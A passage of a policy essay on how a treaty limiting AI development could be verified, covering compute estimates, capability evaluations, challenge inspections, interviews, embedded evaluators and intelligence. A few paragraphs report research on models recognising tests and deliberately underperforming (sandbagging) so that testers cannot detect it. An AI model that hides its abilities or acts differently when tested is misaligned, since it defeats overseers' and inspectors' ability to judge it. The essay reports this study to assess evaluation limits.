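| *Algorithmic progress in language models* | 2.8-fold (1.8 to 5.3) | 3.6-fold (1.9 to 5.6) |
| *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* | 3.5-fold (1.95 to 37) | 2.9-fold (0.3 to 5.1) |
| Ho and colleagues, *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | 6-fold (1 to 50) | 1.7-fold (0.2 to 10) |

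A result below 1 means the model is worse than known methods would predict. Two of the three ranges include 1, so ordinary progress could account for the whole gap.

The compute figures for the earlier models may be wrong too. Epoch AI's *Estimation* explains how the group grades its figures by confidence. Even in the best grade, the 90% range extends a factor of three in each direction. In the next grade it extends a factor of ten, which alone could account for the entire gap in the example. When a company discloses little, Epoch AI sometimes infers its training compute from benchmark scores. Inspectors couldn't use those figures for this check, because the argument would be circular. A treaty body that received declarations from every lab would have better data, if the declarations were true.

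Converting test scores into compute adds another error. Ho and colleagues found that capability rises with compute at different rates in three generations of Meta's Llama models. A lead in capability that corresponds to ten times as much compute at the average rate for the three generations corresponds to about seven times as much at the Llama 2 rate and about 25 times as much at the Llama 3.1 rate.

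Honest companies can also differ by more than the gap in the example. OpenAI released GPT-5 about a month after xAI released Grok 4, and Ho and colleagues note that GPT-5 performed similarly with around a fifth of the training compute. A month of ordinary progress would explain very little of that difference.

Ho and colleagues also tested whether their scale could detect a sudden acceleration in AI progress across the field. In simulations, it usually detected a doubling in speed within two or three months, but it raised a false alarm in 38% of simulations with no acceleration. They recommend using it only to flag cases for further investigation. If a check on individual labs had the same false alarm rate and caught every cheating lab, and one lab in 20 was cheating, only about 12% of the labs it flagged would be cheating.

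A 3.3-fold gap would therefore justify questions but not sanctions. Inspectors could ask the lab to explain its methods, and could read its code and repeat part of the training themselves. If the repeated run supported the declared figure, they could concentrate on the algorithms and the source of the training data. A hundredfold gap, or a smaller one that kept appearing in the same lab's models, would be much harder to explain innocently.

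### How far inspectors could trust the results

Results depend on which tests evaluators choose and how they run them. In April 2026, CAISI tested DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese model with downloadable weights. DeepSeek's own figures suggested that the model was about as capable as American models released two months earlier, but CAISI (2026) concluded that it was about eight months behind. The model scored 90% on a public set of science questions, compared with 91% for Anthropic's Opus 4.6. It scored 44% on a programming test that CAISI had kept private, compared with 60% for Opus 4.6. CAISI had committed to its set of tests in advance, so it couldn't pick the ones that made DeepSeek look bad.

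A company that sells a model wants it to look capable, but under a capability limit the company would have an incentive to make it look less capable. Keeping test questions private would then be less useful, because a model can do badly on questions it has never seen.

CAISI also notes that its scores on SWE-bench Verified, a common programming benchmark, tend to be lower than other evaluators' scores. It thinks this is probably because evaluators use different instructions and software tools and let models process different amounts of text. Two honest teams could therefore disagree about whether a model exceeds a limit. Scher and Thiergart write that evaluators may lack the resources or access to bring out a model's full ability, and that someone may later discover a better way to use it. Benchmarks can also make a model look more useful than it is. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*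 notes that scoring 90% on a programming benchmark doesn't mean a model can build working software.

Models can often recognise a test. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) asked 12 models to distinguish transcripts of tests from transcripts of real use. The probability that a model rated a randomly chosen test transcript as more test-like than a randomly chosen real one was between 0.76 and 0.89, compared with 0.5 for guessing. Each company's newest closed model scored higher than the older ones in its family.

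This experiment measured whether models can recognise a test when asked, not whether they think about it unprompted. *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) cites evidence that they sometimes do. Researchers found internal signs of test recognition on about 26% of SWE-bench Verified problems, but in under 1% of real conversations with Claude.

It is less clear how much recognising a test changes a model's behaviour. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) mentions an outside evaluator that declined to issue an assessment of whether a model behaves as intended, because the model seemed to recognise the tests. It also cites a study in which models that said they were being tested behaved much as they otherwise would. Much of this research concerns how well models behave, so it may not show how often they would hide an ability.

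Deliberate underperformance would be a more direct problem for a capability limit. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) found that testers could not reliably tell deliberately underperforming models from honest ones. A state hiding a violation would have a strong motive to exploit this. Scher and Thiergart want evaluators to be able to prove that they have seen a model's full ability, but think this may be impossible for sufficiently advanced systems.

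Inspectors should give high scores more weight than low ones. A model that solves difficult problems it could not have seen before has the ability to solve them, but a model that fails may lack the ability, the right tools or a reason to try.

Inspectors cannot test a model they never receive. In *The Closing Window*, Barnett notes that a model may take 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train but only a few to run. The weights of the leading open models take up about a terabyte and fit on an ordinary portable drive. A state could train a forbidden model, return most of the chips to declared work and keep using the model on a small cluster. If other states found out, it could not prove that it had deleted every copy. Barnett also expects that states that bar inspectors from military data centers may bar them from classified AI research too, so even an honest state might be unable to show that it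 has no secret programme.

### What outsiders could infer without access

Governments can test a released model without its developer's permission. CAISI finished its assessment of GLM-5.2 about three weeks after the model came out. The British and American institutes were faster with Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) came out a week after the model's release, before the date by which Moonshot had planned to make the weights public. Such tests show only the minimum a developer can do, since it may have a better model that it hasn't released.

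The pattern of scores may also suggest how a developer made a model. Moonshot's Kimi K3 did well on general benchmarks but poorly on hacking tests. Michael Kratsios, a White House adviser, has accused Moonshot of training it on outputs from Anthropic's Fable. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that the uneven scores would make sense if those outputs mostly covered general knowledge, programming and similar work, but this doesn't prove the accusation.

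Prices are less informative because they can fall for many reasons. A company that suddenly charges much less for the same ability might have found a better algorithm, but it might also have cut its profit margin, bought better chips or spent more on training to get a model that costs less to run. A government could also subsidise the price. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* cites price falls of 9-fold to 900-fold a year, depending on the benchmark and the level of performance, far more than the roughly threefold fall due to algorithms.

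Scientific results could be more revealing because other researchers can check them. If a lab published a mathematical proof and no public model could produce anything similar, other states would have reason to suspect that a stronger model existed. But a careful government could keep the proof secret or credit it to its own mathematicians.

Scher and Thiergart expect powerful AI to have large economic and military benefits, some of which outsiders could easily notice. They warn that two important uses, developing better AI and conducting cyber operations, may be hard to detect. The victim of a cyberattack may discover the intrusion but be unable to tell whether a model or a team of skilled people found the weakness. If a lab uses a secret model for research, outsiders may see no sign of it until the lab chooses to release the result.

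Companies have kept important models private for months. In *How useful is the information you get*, a post on the AI safety group Redwood Research's blog, Buck estimates that OpenAI finished pre-training GPT-4 about seven months before releasing it and kept o1 secret for ten months. More recently, Anthropic published test results for its Mythos model one month after staff began using it. Buck thinks competition has shortened these delays, but expects them to grow if one company pulls far ahead.

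A treaty that held back every lab's best models would also reduce the pressure to release them, and a government programme without customers would face little of that pressure anyway. Currently, secret advantages don't last long. Epoch AI found that the best models with downloadable weights have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026. If other countries obeyed a treaty, they would catch up much more slowly, so a secret model could stay ahead for years. Its results would then stand out more if anyone saw them, which would give the government a reason to use it only for AI research and hacking. So a state could probably hide a model for much longer than OpenAI hid o1.

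## Inspections, interviews and intelligence when nobody volunteers

Many people who know something useful about a violation never volunteer it, because they are afraid or don't realise it matters. Inspectors can interview them. A treaty can also give some people a duty to watch and report, and governments can spy on the few who make the decisions.

### Challenge inspections

*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) lists what inspectors could check on a visit. In a data center, they could compare the chips' serial numbers with the register, read activity logs and look for signs of tampering. At an AI developer, they could review code and interview staff. Routine visits cover declared sites, but a challenge inspection can target any site that another party suspects.

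The Chemical Weapons Convention gives a suspected state at least 12 hours' notice before inspectors reach the country. The state can then negotiate over which parts of the site they may see, but it has to give them some access within 108 hours of their arrival, so the whole process can take five days. This delay may not matter much at a chemical plant, because traces of banned chemicals are hard to remove, but an AI lab could delete a model in minutes. An AI treaty would therefore have to make operators keep copies of their logs where they can't quickly erase them, and treat missing records as a breach.

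As of 2025, no country had requested a challenge inspection under the Chemical Weapons Convention, which came into force in 1997. A request is a formal accusation, and the accuser is embarrassed if the suspicious activity turns out to be innocent. A request also reveals to the suspect that somebody has been watching.

If inspectors suspected a split training run, they could copy and compare the starting and final weights of each job. They could check a declaration by recalculating the total from the raw logs. Secret research is harder to find this way, because a team of four with eight chips may work at an address nobody suspects. Wasil and colleagues note that a developer could also hide its code or move the work to an organisation that isn't registered as an AI developer.

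The number of visits matters too. New START, the last treaty to limit American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, allowed each side 18 inspections a year. Each side had at most a few dozen sites to inspect, so 18 visits could cover a large share of them. On some visits, inspectors picked a missile at a base and counted its warheads. Both sides stopped inspections in March 2020 because of the pandemic, Russia later refused to resume them, and the treaty expired in February 2026.

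An AI treaty with a low registration threshold could cover thousands of sites. Suppose a state has 1,000 registered sites and is cheating at 50 of them. Eighteen random inspections would have about a 60% chance of including at least one of the 50. If it is cheating at only one site, the chance is 1.8%, so inspectors would need some reason to choose that site.

### Interviews

An interview can uncover a violation that the employee doesn't know about, because the interviewer has information the employee lacks. In the example of the run declared as twelve jobs, a researcher may know that job seven continued job six but not that the company declared them as separate runs. An inspector who has read the declaration can ask where job seven's starting weights came from. The researcher may give an honest and incriminating answer while thinking it describes ordinary work.

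The same approach could expose some false totals. Inspectors could ask every team leader how much computing the team used, and add up the answers. If the company declared that 15% of its computing went to capabilities research and the answers for that research come to 21%, the inspectors have found a discrepancy that none of the leaders knew about. If inspectors only asked whether anything was wrong, most staff would honestly say no. Adding up the answers would fail if the undeclared computing went to a team that the inspectors had never heard of.

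Members of a secret research team know they have something to hide, so inspectors have to expect lies, which people are bad at spotting. In a 2006 review of experiments, the psychologists Charles Bond and Bella DePaulo found that people correctly judged 47% of lies and 61% of true statements. At those rates, interviewers who questioned 500 researchers, four of them lying, would suspect about two of the liars and nearly 200 honest people.

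Interviewers would do better to ask for details they can check, such as what each person worked on, with whom and on which machines. A leading researcher whose colleagues can't account for six months of work would deserve a second interview. Interviewing each of 500 researchers for three hours twice a year would take 3,000 hours, or perhaps three full-time interviewers.

Direct questions may also persuade people to disclose a breach when they would never have contacted a hotline. Suppose each person who knows about a breach has a 1% chance of reporting it in a year unprompted, but a 10% chance of admitting it in an interview. Annual interviews would then raise the chance of at least one disclosure in a year from 26% to 96% if 30 people know, and from 4% to 34% if four do. The 10% is invented, and people who agreed to take part in a secret project may well be less likely to admit it.

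Wasil and colleagues suggest regular in-person interviews because an employer might physically or digitally prevent staff from contacting a treaty body. If inspectors interview everyone privately for the same length of time, the employer also can't easily tell who talked. A treaty could legally require staff to answer. Many countries protect people from having to incriminate themselves, so inspectors would need the power to offer immunity, which could also encourage a junior member of a conspiracy to confess.

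### Rules that create a witness

A treaty can ensure that more people know both the facts and what the company declares. For example, one employee could certify the log of computing jobs, another could certify how the company classified them, and a third could sign the total. Each would have to send a copy of their part directly to the treaty body and read the final declaration before the company files it. An executive who wanted to change the total would then need all three to cooperate.

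Three more people who know about a lie add little to the chance that someone will report it later. At the 1% rate, going from four people to seven raises the chance of a report within a year from about 4% to 7%. The rule probably does more good before the lie, because the executive has to ask three people for help and any of them might refuse. If each has a 30% chance of refusing, the chance that all three agree is 34%.

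British banks must appoint an officer who receives staff's suspicions of money laundering and passes them to the authorities. An officer who fails to report can go to prison for up to five years, so keeping quiet is also risky. An AI treaty could require each large lab to have a similar compliance officer, who must report to the treaty body abroad as well as to the national government. It could also require the officer to confirm every month that they have had full access and found no breach. An officer under pressure could then raise the alarm by not sending the confirmation.

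Executives could still choose an officer loyal to them or keep the officer away from the evidence. The treaty body could make this harder by approving appointments and dismissals and paying the officer's salary. An officer who could walk into any meeting would be even harder to mislead, but few companies would welcome that access.

### Evaluators who work inside the labs

Outsiders who work in a lab don't depend on it for their careers the way employees do. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to give outside evaluators continuing, employee-like access. He compared them to the supervisors who sometimes work inside banks (quoted in Gyges 2026, *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*). Their tasks would include checking that the company keeps its safety commitments and reporting incidents.

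Anthropic announced on 15 October that a METR team had started (*An update on independent evaluators*, 2026). Six METR staff have company equipment and workspace in Anthropic's offices (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools*, 2026). Anthropic can make them redact certain sensitive findings but can't veto their reports (Boero, *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, 2026).

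METR's assessment of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research took just over eleven weeks, from 12 August to 29 October. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that a METR team equivalent to about two and a half full-time people held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on training compute, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models. Anthropic could redact any non-public information, but METR had the right to disclose when Anthropic had done so and whether its own findings depended on the redacted material.

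This kind of access can expose errors that outsiders would miss. METR (2026) reviewed part of Anthropic's February risk report using unpublished material and found that the company had counted one missing answer in a staff survey as a "no". METR agreed with the report's conclusion that the risk was very low, but thought its evidence was inadequate. In its November *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR again agreed that the risk had been low, but considered it plausible that Anthropic's models had crossed an early warning threshold by July. Anthropic had invited scrutiny, so these disagreements are weak evidence of how well METR would do against a company with a breach to hide.

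OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, named four outside assessors. The table draws on the assessors' announcements and on the terms Mowshowitz (2026) quotes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

| Assessor | What it will study | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models try to undermine the controls on them | It can publish what employees say only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently |
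| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | The first phase covers only that run |
| Transluce | OpenAI's own tests for problems such as deception | It can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally |
| Goodfire | The internal workings of models, to monitor and correct training | Its findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers |

Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six working inside OpenAI for four months. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week pilot and says that Transluce's access isn't comparable to an employee's. Transluce needs OpenAI's approval for its staff and for any further access, and OpenAI can request redactions of non-public information. Transluce will publish a list of what it asked for and what OpenAI refused, and a committee of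 the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the full report.

Critics quoted in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) said the access OpenAI gives assessors falls well short of the "employee-like access" that chief executive Sam Altman promised in September. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. If an employee whom OpenAI has not approved in advance approaches Apollo, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before a substantive conversation, which would give an employee with something to report good reason to stay away. OpenAI replied that there are no standards for such assessments yet, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships.

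OpenAI designed these pilots to study how models behave, so judging them as treaty inspections would be unfair. A treaty would need residents who could read the compute logs, choose whom to interview and report a breach without the company's permission, and it would have to protect their position. Gyges objects that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has, and quotes METR's statement that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies.

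A 1987 treaty banning intermediate-range missiles let up to 30 American inspectors live beside a Soviet missile factory in Votkinsk and check departing vehicles large enough to carry a banned missile. Soviet inspectors did the same at a plant in Utah. Both sides could do this without learning much about the other's missile designs, but someone checking an AI lab for forbidden research would have to look at the research.

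### When the violator is a state

All these arrangements need some cooperation from the lab's host government. If that government is behind the violation, it can refuse visas, coach staff before interviews and appoint an intelligence officer as the lab's compliance officer.

A legal right to private interviews may not help much. In 2002, the UN Security Council authorised inspectors in Iraq to question scientists without officials present and to take them and their families abroad. Many scientists initially insisted on having an official in the room or a tape recorder running. A recording would let them prove to their government that they had not said anything dangerous.

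A state's refusal to admit inspectors is weak evidence of cheating, because even a complying state has reasons to limit access. Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, draws on the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, who argue that access which reassures a rival can also expose weaknesses the rival could exploit in a war. Daley thinks AI could make this worse, because better analysis lets inspectors detect more violations but also infer more secrets from the same data.

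Expelling inspectors is a much clearer warning. North Korea expelled nuclear inspectors at the end of 2002 and did not test a weapon until October 2006, so other countries had almost four years to react. But a state with enough chips could finish a forbidden training run within weeks of expelling inspectors.

### Intelligence on small groups

If four people agree on a false declaration, everyone with first-hand knowledge has taken part in the lie. An intelligence service can still intercept their messages, steal their documents or recruit one of them, perhaps with money or by exploiting a grievance. It could also recruit an assistant who sees the papers. Labs that use AI agents put more of their instructions in writing, which gives an intelligence service more to steal.

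Iraq's disclosures in 1995 show how much can depend on one person. After the 1991 Gulf War, the Security Council required Iraq to declare and give up its chemical, biological and nuclear weapons programmes, and sent in inspectors with unusually broad powers. For four years, Iraq denied making biological weapons. The inspectors learned from suppliers that Iraq had imported about 39 tonnes of nutrients used to grow bacteria, far more than its hospitals needed. On 1 July 1995, Iraq admitted that it had produced biological agents, but denied putting them into weapons.

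In August Hussein Kamel, Saddam Hussein's son-in-law, who had run the weapons programmes, fled to Jordan. Iraqi officials expected him to talk, and within weeks they admitted that Iraq had filled bombs and missile warheads with biological agents and had begun a crash programme in 1990 to build a nuclear weapon. They blamed Kamel for hiding all this and led the inspectors to a chicken farm that held more than half a million pages of documents.

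Kamel had helped to organise the concealment, and seems to have fled because of a family feud rather than a bad conscience. A treaty body can't plan for that kind of luck, but the inspectors weren't relying on it entirely. They had already used records of imported nutrients to force a partial admission.

Kamel also told the inspectors that Iraq had destroyed its banned weapons. The American and British governments did not believe him, but his claim was largely true, and American search teams found no stockpiles after the 2003 invasion. In February 2003 the US secretary of state, Colin Powell, played intercepted Iraqi conversations to the Security Council and described mobile biological weapons laboratories that did not exist. The main source for the laboratories was an Iraqi in Germany, codenamed Curveball, whom American analysts had not interviewed. Any government accused on secret evidence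 can now cite this case.

A government that accuses another of a violation can't always answer doubts by publishing more evidence. If it releases an intercepted call, it reveals that it can listen to that phone. If only four people attended a meeting, quoting one of them may identify the source, who could go to prison or be killed. But if the government withholds the details, other countries have to trust the accused country's rival, which has reasons to exaggerate.

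Stolen documents are also open to dispute. In 2018 Israeli agents took tens of thousands of pages about past nuclear weapons work from a warehouse in Tehran, and Iran called them fakes. The documents became harder to dismiss after international inspectors found traces of uranium at undeclared sites connected with that work.

For an AI treaty, intelligence would probably be most useful for directing inspectors. A government with a secret source could give them an address or the name of a cluster whose logs they should check, and other countries could judge what the inspectors found. This is less useful when the secret is an algorithm that a few researchers carry in their heads.

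### Adequate verification

No combination of these methods would catch every breach, so the parties have to decide how much uncertainty they can accept. In early 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union were negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests. Seismologists could not always tell an underground test from an earthquake, so the Americans wanted seven on-site inspections a year. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, offered three. Both numbers were political judgements about how much doubt a government could tolerate. Daley points out that neither came from a technical expert. The negotiations for a complete ban failed, and the treaty the two countries signed later that year did not ban underground tests.

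An invented example illustrates the difference between three inspections and seven. Suppose seismologists recorded 20 suspicious tremors in a year, and one was a nuclear test. If inspectors chose which tremors to investigate at random, three visits would have a 15% chance of finding the test and seven would have a 35% chance. If five of the tremors were tests, the chance of finding at least one would be 60% with three visits and 92% with seven. Seven inspections might well have deterred a series of tests, but they could not have shown that no test had taken place.

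American officials later defended arms control treaties by a standard known as adequate verification, which meant they could detect a breach large enough to matter in time to respond. The standard allows for small violations that would give the other side no real advantage. Nuclear inspectors have put numbers on both the size of a breach and the time to detect it. The International Atomic Energy Agency treats 8 kilograms of plutonium as roughly enough for a bomb, and it aims to detect the loss of that much separated plutonium within a month because a state could turn it into a weapon within weeks. It allows a year for uranium that would first need much more enrichment.

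An AI treaty would need similar figures. Wasil and colleagues want reliable warning before a violator gains any meaningful advantage, and Daley suggests that the parties agree in advance which breaches are significant and what the consequences will be. A register off by ten chips might be acceptable, but a hidden cluster of 50,000 H100s would not. At half their peak 16-bit speed, those chips could complete a run of 10^26 FLOP in about 47 days.

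Suppose other countries would need two weeks to notice the cluster, five days to get inspectors inside and eleven days to agree on a response and carry it out. They would be done after 30 days, 17 days before the training run ended. But better software would shorten the run. The time needed to train an equally good model would fall to 30 days in about five months if algorithmic efficiency triples every year, or in about 13 months if it grows by 50% a year. After that, a cheat would finish before anyone could respond.

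Software progress may therefore leave too little time for the standard to work. The violator might also use the finished model to develop a better one, extending its lead while other governments were still arguing about the evidence. Daley adds that a state that expects a lead to be lasting and decisive would have no incentive to accept monitoring.

There are reasons to be less pessimistic about hidden clusters. A cheat first has to acquire and install 50,000 chips, which could take many months and gives other countries an earlier chance to notice. A new model also brings no immediate military or economic advantage, because its owner still has to test and deploy it. Other countries could respond faster by keeping chips and staff ready to resume training, although this would also make it easier for them to leave the treaty.

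A better algorithm gives much less warning, because people outside the team might not be able to detect anything until the violator already has the finished model.
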